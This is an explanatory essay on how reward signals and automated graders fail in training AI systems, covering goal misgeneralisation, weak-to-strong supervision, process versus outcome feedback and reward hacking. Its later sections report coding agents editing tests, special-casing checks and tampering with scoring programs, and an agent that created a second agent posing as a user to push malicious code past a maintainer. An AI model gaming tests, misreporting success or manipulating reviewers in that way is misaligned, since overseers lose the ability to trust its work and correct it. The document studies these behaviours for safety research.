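Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This differs from reward hacking, in which a policy scores highly on a flawed measure, because the CoinRun agents scored poorly on a measure that had no flaws. Scoring the training levels more carefully would not have helped, because those scores contained no mistakes.

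Counting how often an agent collects the coin can hide its failure to seek the coin out. According to *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

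The agent could also have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, since both goals fitted the training levels. To find out which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. Their agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. But the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

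In another game, the agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up a substitute goal like this when it is simpler to learn than the true goal or can be achieved more often.

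### Examples that tell two goals apart

When just 2% of the training levels in CoinRun had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more often in the test levels, and a larger share helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

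Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in mazes where it always lay in the upper right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then varied the training mazes by letting the cheese appear within a region around the corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide until that region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed success.

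So a small amount of extra feedback can be enough, as it was with Wang's random checks, if it covers cases where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. Such cases are easy to provide in CoinRun because the game registers a collected coin wherever it lies. Developers can also collect varied examples of tasks that people cannot judge, but they have no reliable reward for these tasks, so they cannot use the same remedy where it is most needed.

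CoinRun agents also started training with no knowledge of the game. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and many habits, which can influence which of two equally rewarded behaviours it learns. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that a model prepared with certain traits and rewarded only on observed episodes came to behave differently on unobserved ones. In two of three settings, controls without those traits did not. Prior knowledge can also help developers if the model already understands the task well enough that feedback only has to show which task people mean.

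### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this more hopeful possibility in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed for most tasks, they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable model.

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
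2. They trained the large model, called the student, on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. For comparison, they trained the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which shows what the large model can do with good teaching.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 percentage points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches the small model has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. A student with a high PGR can still make many errors. A PGR of 80% here means 84% accuracy, so the student gets 16% of questions wrong, compared with 10% at the ceiling.

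The models came from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They did three kinds of task: choosing between two answers to questions adapted from 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics and common sense, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

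| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | a term rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some narrow gaps | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| People's preferences | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training without labels, though a large gap remained |

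Students outperformed their teachers in almost every combination. Burns and colleagues suggest that the weak labels only had to draw out abilities the student already had. A model that can write complicated code, for instance, probably also has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked.

The poor result on preferences matters most for RLHF, because a reward model's job is to predict preferences. If a weak teacher predicts them correctly 60% of the time and the ceiling is 75%, a PGR of 10% gives a reward model that is right 61.5% of the time. Burns and colleagues measured only this accuracy and did not train a policy against the reward models. The experiments on overoptimisation suggest that such a policy would learn to exploit many of the reward model's errors.

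### Learning the teacher's mistakes

The student in these experiments trains to reproduce its teacher's labels, so with enough data and training it should reproduce the mistakes too. All three kinds of task showed signs of this. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had gone through the training data once. Stopping training at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and 5 on preferences. But finding the peak requires correct labels, which developers don't have for tasks nobody can judge.

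The confidence term reduced the copying by rewarding the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher. This works if the student's own predictions are usually better than the teacher's, as they were on most language benchmarks. When the gap between teacher and student was narrow, the term did little or made the results worse. A developer therefore has to know whether the term will help in a given case. Burns and colleagues could find out because they had the right answers, and they checked their methods against them many times during development, though they kept the largest model and about half of the language benchmarks aside for the end.

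Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to learn any pattern, including mistakes. They suspect that how well a student generalises depends a good deal on how easy the errors are to imitate. In some early tests with artificial teachers, students generalised better when the teacher's errors were harder to copy.

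*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later used the same three steps and measure. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to explain the results by deriving bounds on the student's error, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must be accurate, its confidence must match how often it is right, and the student must not train on the weak model's labels for too long.

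The same study proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 on the study's measure, and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.10 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher exactly has no guaranteed gain. The assumptions matter because a student could also disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes.

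### Easy examples and hard tests

In Burns and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher labelled every example, often wrongly. Developers who give feedback only on tasks people can judge instead have good labels for the easy examples and none for the hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied this case by training language models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones. They used seven definitions of difficulty. Six were based on human standards, such as the school grade a question was meant for, and one on how poorly a model predicted the answer.

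Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard test questions as models trained on hard questions. Hase and colleagues conclude that developers who care most about hard tasks may still be better off collecting easy examples, because labels for hard questions take more effort to obtain and contain more errors.

This result is old for the field, but it is the clearest case in which leaving the hard tasks without feedback did little harm. The CoinRun agents failed under what looks like the same condition. The difference probably lies in what the systems had learned beforehand and in what other behaviour could have earned the reward. A language model trained on a wide range of text has already learned something about answering science questions, and easy and hard questions call for much the same behaviour. In CoinRun, running right earned the reward during training just as well as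 seeking the coin did, and was apparently easier to learn.

Neither Burns and colleagues nor Hase and colleagues used RL in these tests. Their models learned from labelled examples and were tested mostly on questions with a choice or a short answer that was either right or wrong. A model has far more room to produce work that only looks finished when it writes a report, a research plan or a large program. Good results on hard exam questions are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy trained by RL would take shortcuts on open-ended tasks that nobody checks.

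### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, opened *What failure looks like* (2019) by arguing that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow-moving catastrophe. Training can improve anything that has a score, but it improves other things only as far as they happen to correlate with something scored.

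Suppose a city uses an AI system to plan health campaigns. The city can count the people each campaign reaches within a week, but changes in their health take decades to appear and have many other causes. A weak planner may reach more people mainly by making the campaigns clearer, while a stronger one may also find messages that spread widely but don't improve anyone's health. The count could therefore become a worse guide to health benefits as the planner becomes more capable.

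People can notice when a measure leads them astray. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his own diet, and the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After several more failed attempts, he chose a common-sense diet instead. But Christiano was thinking of failures that are much harder to spot. In the discussion below the essay, he imagined training a system to take actions whose results look acceptable to people on video. Such a system would probably avoid obvious harm. When something did go badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for people to follow.

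Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, asked whether such a system might tamper with the camera instead. Christiano thought weaker AI systems could prevent this until quite late, because most ways of tampering pass through stages that a weaker system could recognise and penalise. Shulman replied that outcomes between success and complete failure would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control.

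### Does a more capable model generalise better?

The experiments with weak teachers count against a simple version of Christiano's argument, in which more capable systems match their feedback more closely, errors included. The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than the smaller ones did. On the language benchmarks, the PGR also rose with the size of the student, but on chess puzzles it fell, and on preferences it stayed low at every size.

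Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too favourable. First, the text their models had read before the experiment contained plenty of examples of people doing such tasks well. No such text exists for tasks beyond human ability, so the relevant knowledge may be harder to draw out. Second, future models will probably have a detailed grasp of how people judge things, whereas the students in the experiment may have had no ready-made idea of their small teacher model's mistakes, which would have made those mistakes harder to copy. "Give the right answer" and "give the answer a person would approve" earn the same reward on every task that people judge correctly, just as going right and getting the coin did.

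Current systems offer some support for both sides. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned". That would be surprising if training on the tasks people can judge usually produced bad goals elsewhere. But Hubinger was still very worried about future models, so he did not think good behaviour today settled the question.

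In 2019, Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, but he has since become much more worried. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Hinton described RLHF as a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for a high score and does not teach it to want to help. Hinton added that a system whose answers people like may not be pursuing the goals they intended.

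Christiano's example was a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. While working on a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a project maintainer stood in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. The incident shows a capable agent treating human checking as an obstacle, but it does not show that missing feedback on some kinds of task caused this behaviour.

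In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His forecast also reflects other concerns, including very fast progress, weak security at AI companies and immature risk assessment, so it is not an estimate of how badly systems generalise from the tasks people can judge.

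### Work that is hard to grade

The claim that training favours what people can measure has two parts, one about skill and one about goals, and they need different evidence. A system may get better at graded tasks and fall behind on the rest. Separately, a system may be able to do an ungraded task but use its ability to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did.

In Ye and Benton's experiment with research plans, training on a stronger model's scores improved the plans more than twice as much as training on the weak, unrefreshed proxy. This result is evidence about skill. It shows that better feedback can improve at least one kind of open-ended work, as judged by a stronger model.

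Goals are harder to test on tasks people can't judge. In CoinRun, anyone can see the character run past the coin, but people can't tell from a weak research plan whether the model could have written a better one. Burns and colleagues could find out what their student models were capable of by training the same models on correct labels, which don't exist for tasks nobody can judge.

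## Final answers graded and reasoning left ungraded

Feedback can also cover only part of an output. A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers may grade only the answer. The reasoning then affects the reward only by making a right answer more or less likely.

### Right answers from faulty steps

Outcome feedback is based on the final result, while process feedback is based on each step that leads to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The study is dated, since its 70-billion-parameter model got more than a fifth of these problems wrong without a reward model's help, but it directly measured how often the model reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.

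For the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept those with the right final answer, regardless of the steps, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. Annotators then used 200 problems per model to look for serious mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

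| Training | How the final answer was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

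The first two models have almost the same accuracy on final answers. But out of 1,000 problems, the first gives about 150 right answers with faulty reasoning, and the second about 90. In one example, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

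The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The rates for the first two models are 7.9% and 4.8% if only mistakes found by both annotators count, and 31.7% and 18.0% if mistakes found by either count. The outcome-trained model does worse either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The third row is more surprising because that reward model was trained only on final answers, yet it still removed most of the faulty reasoning. Its judgments agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad conduct can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating users can raise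 their reported satisfaction.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), another study now mainly of historical interest, used process feedback on a much larger scale at OpenAI. On MATH, a harder set of problems, process feedback clearly outperformed outcome feedback, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample. This took 800,000 human labels on individual steps, which covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). For about 95% of the data, labellers saw the wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highest, so their work focused on the errors it was most likely to miss.

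Labelling on this scale is expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common substitute. A program has a model continue the solution many times from each step, and rates the step by how many continuations reach the right answer. This requires no human labels, but the ratings still depend on final answers, so the step about "2 days in a day" could score well.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took outcome feedback much further in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied RL to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on human examples of reasoning, because they suspected that such examples would limit what the model could discover. A program computed the reward, which gave equal weight to reaching a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. The researchers avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies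 exploit such models during long training.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm scored each one by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right and all have the correct format, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The score applies to the whole output, so a muddled step or a sudden change of language in a right answer is reinforced along with the steps that solved the problem.

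The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers brought it to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its training data.

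To produce the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the company returned to the base model and added human influence in several stages. It first trained the model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that these included reasoning by R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. The company then used RL with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. After further training on examples, it ran a final round of RL that included reward models for helpfulness and safety.

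| Version | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics contest) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 |
| After readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| After RL with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| After more examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 |

The final model beat R1-Zero on AIME but stayed more than 9 points behind it on the Chinese contest and about 4 behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models differed in many other ways, so readability alone does not explain these gaps. In a separate test, the language reward slightly reduced performance, but the researchers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

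### Why an ungraded property drifts

A reward for correct answers does not directly favour any language, but it can change the language of the reasoning if the model solves problems more reliably in one language than in another. Suppose a model answering questions in Ukrainian reasons in English 5% of the time, and its Ukrainian reasoning is right half the time. In each round of training, the developers keep the correct solutions and train the model to use each language as often as those solutions do.

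| English reasoning is right | Share of English after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| 55% | 12% | 26% |
| 70% | 60% | 98% |

In the first row, only chance or side effects of other learning can change the share of English. In the other rows, each round multiplies the odds of English by the ratio of the two success rates, so whichever option has the higher success rate comes to dominate, slowly if its advantage is small and quickly if it is large.

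Real training follows this pattern fairly well. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models on school mathematics translated into five languages. On Ukrainian problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its output fell from 83% to 0.3%. The model switched to English at the same point in training that its accuracy jumped. On Chinese problems, the same model gained 7 percentage points and kept writing in Chinese.

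Harder problems made the drift worse. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 94% of its words in Korean when it trained on the school problems alone. When Park and colleagues added harder ones, the share fell to 14.5% on the school test, and accuracy on a more difficult test rose from 27% to 47%. The drift also depended on the model trying English in the first place. Making the Llama model's sampling slightly less random kept 81% of its words in Ukrainian but lowered its accuracy by 5 points.

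### What it costs to grade the language

In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how strong a language reward has to be. They trained two models to answer mathematics questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Their strict reward gave −1 to any output that was not entirely in the question's language. A right answer in the right language earned 1, plus up to 1 more if its reasoning matched the model's own successful reasoning in English, as judged by another language model. They compared this with a soft reward that gave 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right language.

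| Reward | 1.5B model: right language | 1.5B model: right answer | 7B model: right language | 7B model: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Accuracy and soft language reward | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| Strict reward, first round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| Strict reward, second round | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

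Models trained with the strict reward scored lower than those trained on accuracy alone, by 14 points for the small model and 9 for the large one after the first round, and by 7 and 4 after the second. Later work has cited the experiment as showing that a language term repairs the damage without reducing accuracy, but that is true only in comparison with the models before training, and for the larger model only after the second round. Without the bonus for matching the English reasoning, the small model got only 31.7% right. That bonus is a form of process feedback, and its value depended on the judge, since the small model did worse with a weaker judge than with no bonus.

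The soft reward was unreliable because it favours reasoning in English whenever English raises accuracy by more than about 11 percentage points. Reasoning in English loses 0.1 for language but gains 0.9 times any improvement in accuracy. Under the strict reward, reasoning in English can never increase the total, however accurate it is. In the large model, Korean was the only language that disappeared completely, and it was also the language in which the accuracy-only model had the largest lead over the strictly trained one, at 13 points. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the small model abandoned Portuguese too, where the same lead was about 7 points.

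### Greek reasoning that survived

A newer experiment shows that the drift is not inevitable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) worked with much larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 36 billion parameters. When asked questions in Greek, the original Qwen model wrote none of 1,000 reasoning texts in Greek. After training on Greek examples, it reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time.

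The researchers then applied RL to this model, rewarding it for correct answers, the requested answer format and finishing within the length limit, but not for language. The share of reasoning in Greek barely changed, from 97.98% to 98.22%, although earlier results had led them to expect that it might decline. The share of answers without the requested final line, which was part of the graded format, fell from 24.1% to 2.5%. A control run with random rewards left both figures almost unchanged.

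The most likely reason is that English offered little advantage. In a separate test on the same questions, an earlier version of the model did about equally well in either language, and the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance. This model was close to the first row of the table in the Ukrainian example. The run was also short, at 16,000 answers, and half the ordinary training questions were in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit their conclusion to training of this kind and size, and they ran each version only once.

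Their study also shows that developers who track only accuracy can fail to notice that a model's reasoning has changed language. The best version trained on Greek examples scored 76.5% on a Greek test and the original model scored 77.2%, although only one of them reasoned in Greek. Changing the random seed alone moved the score by up to 7.7 points.

A language check also doesn't establish that the reasoning is good. While testing a draft of their reward before training, the researchers found that fluent Greek text with no calculation in it could earn full marks, so they required the reasoning to contain an intermediate result.

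### Human examples as a second grader

Many qualities are harder to count than Greek letters. Programmers usually want a bug fixed with a small, recognisable change, but a unit test passes a complete rewrite just as readily. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human examples to grade such qualities. They train a second model, the discriminator, to tell human work from the policy's. The policy's reward is

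reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that a human produced it)

The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, so it resembles the refreshed reward models described earlier, except that nobody has to judge new outputs. An ideal discriminator gives an output a probability h/(h + m) of being human-written, where h is how often people produce work with its features and m is how often the policy does. In one experiment, a model trained to write stories that a language-model judge preferred gave more than half of them an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. An ideal discriminator that judged only tone would give an ominous story at most 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and any other story about 0.64. The policy therefore gains by writing fewer ominous stories until the proportions match and every story gets 0.5.

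The researchers tested the method on three tasks.

- In bug fixing, it raised the share of programs that passed every test from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone. The size of its changes closely matched those of human programmers. The model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite the whole program, although its instructions told it not to.
- In story writing, its stories beat human ones 22% of the time according to a different judge, up from 2%. Training on the judge's preference alone did slightly better, but its stories were less varied and less like human ones.
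- In number puzzles where the model could tamper with the program that checked it, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Without the discriminator it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

The last result is striking because a tenth of the examples, which another AI model had written, contained cheating. Damani and colleagues think the discriminator learned to recognise cheating as typical of the policy once it became common. Multiplying the two scores mattered because, when the researchers added them instead, a cheating solution could still earn the reward for passing the check.

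The KL penalty worked less well because it compares the models word by word. A cheating solution can consist mostly of words the starting model would have used, so the penalty stays small even though the solution as a whole is unacceptable.

The method's results depend on what the discriminator sees. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. Showing it short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better. In the bug-fixing and puzzle tasks, the researchers removed the reasoning before the discriminator saw the output, so the human examples shaped the finished work but the reasoning went ungraded.

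### Which parts to grade

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Whether a measure is complete depends on which parts of the output people will use. A correct number is enough for someone who needs only the number, but a pupil learning the method also needs sound steps. Process feedback can also remove a reason for the policy to manipulate the people who give it. If they judge each action separately, the policy gets no extra reward for an action that makes them easier to please later.

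If the reward depends on how acceptable the reasoning looks, a model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its reward, while still acting on what it omits. Grading only final answers doesn't keep the reasoning readable, so developers who want to use it to find problems have reason to reward its language and legibility. They also have reason to be more cautious about rewarding its content. They can still have people read samples of the reasoning without using those people's judgments in training.

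DeepSeek trained R1 with a helpfulness reward model that scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the summary, which rewarded R1 for keeping unsafe content out of both.

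## Automated tests in place of human reviewers

A program can grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known one. Most programming tasks have many acceptable solutions, so developers often use automated tests to grade coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. If the tests alone set the reward and nobody reads the code, training favours whatever makes the tests pass.

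### How training on tests works

The training loop has four steps.

1. The agent receives a task, such as a bug report, and a copy of the program it has to change.
2. It makes several separate attempts. In each one it can edit files and often run the tests itself.
3. After each attempt, a program runs the test suite, a collection of inputs with expected results. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
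4. An RL algorithm makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely.

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and three tests check it. A program that stores the three expected outputs and returns every other list unchanged would pass all three tests, as would a program that sorts any list.

| Input | Correct output | Program that sorts | Program with stored outputs |
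|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (tested) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5, 4 (tested) | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 9, 7, 8 (tested) | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 6, 2 (not tested) | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 6, 2 |

Both programs earn a reward of 1, although the second cannot sort. A test suite is therefore a proxy, even though a program computes the score exactly. Many different behaviours get the same score, and some of them are useless. This leaves room for reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such rewards are safe from it because they are objective. The agent may also be able to alter the computer that runs the tests, and so change the measurement instead of improving its work.

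How fast a shortcut spreads depends on how often honest attempts succeed. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 2% of its attempts and the shortcut always passes the tests. In each round, training makes the agent take the shortcut as often as it appeared among the passing attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass | Shortcuts after 1 round | Shortcuts after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 3% |
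| 20% | 9% | 93% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A shortcut that passes the tests has little advantage on easy tasks but soon dominates on hard ones. If honest attempts never pass, the agent can learn only from shortcuts.

OpenAI encountered a simple version of this problem in 2016, when it trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle and collect bonus items for points instead of finishing the race. It had no information about what a race is or what its developers wanted, so it couldn't detect that it was exploiting the score.

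### What METR found in 2025

Language models have much more information about what people want, but they still exploit scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks in software and AI research.

METR looked for cheating by o3 on two sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. On HCAST, it had another model flag suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with unusually high scores, and then every run on the kinds of task where they had found cheating. People reviewed the flagged runs in both cases. They found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and about 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. In some runs it found an answer that the scoring program had already computed, and in others it interfered with the scoring.

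METR suspects that the rates differ because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Both counts could be far too low. When METR tried its two detection methods on an older model's runs, it found five cases in total, only two of which both methods detected.

After o3 had planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference to how often o3 cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results from running one task 20 times with each of several prompts. o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The rate was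 70% when the prompt described the work as helping research on Alzheimer's disease. With so few runs, chance could explain the differences between these rates.

METR also paid people to do its tasks, and paid more for higher scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way, though people occasionally used simpler tricks, such as starting their clock late.

These were tests of a finished model, and o3 received no reward for its scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat during training, because the evaluation tasks probably resemble the ones developers use for RL. That is plausible, but these tests cannot confirm it.

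### Tests that contradict the instructions

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has cheated or found a clever solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by creating tasks that no agent could complete honestly. They started with 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real open-source projects, and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They then made two versions of each task. In one, they changed the expected result of a single test so that it contradicted the written description. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

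The researchers told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions. GPT-5, the strongest model they tried, passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with a single changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with a changed result, it passed only 2.9%.

Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as recognising a particular test and treating it as a special case. Agents cheated more often on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated program fairly well before it can cheat.

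The researchers then changed the conditions under which the agents worked.

| Change | Effect on cheating in bug-fixing tasks |
|---|---|
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 rose from 54% to 66%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 50% to 55% |
| Several submissions, with test results after each | average over all models rose from 33% to 38% |
| Tests that agents can read but not edit | stopped cheating by editing, but not other methods |
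| Tests that agents cannot see | fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Option to flag the task for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

The first and last rows, and the average in the second row, are for contradictory tests. Instructions mattered far more on the short problems, where the strictest wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%.

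Letting agents ask for a person reduced cheating by OpenAI's models, even though no person ever replied and the run ended when an agent asked. Without that option, agents had to use all their turns and received a failure report after every unsuccessful submission. Some of the cheating therefore happened because agents had no acceptable way to stop.

### Rates in 2026

Newer models still game tests, but how often they do so varies greatly with the task. Rogero's review, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several measurements. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on impossible coding problems. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises METR's findings on its hardest tasks, and The Decoder reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

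| Model | Task and behaviour | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%; 37.5% with a prompt against hacking | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same problems | 37.5%; 20.0% with the prompt | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to cheat when recreating large programs without their source code | about 80% of runs | Rogero |
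| Claude Opus 4.8 | Finding a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of successful bug fixes | Rogero |
| Several companies' models | Cheating on METR's hardest tasks | 16% of apparent successes | *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* |
| Five OpenAI and Anthropic models | Breaking the rules of security exercises | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | The Decoder |
| Coding agents in ordinary use | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks | nearly 2% of sessions | Rogero |

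The last figure comes from the setting closest to everyday use, and it is far lower than most of the others. Researchers often choose hard or impossible tasks because these make cheating more likely. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or unauthorised actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them.

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of human work, at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. Excluding runs with detected cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. It had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it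 had tested with the same software.

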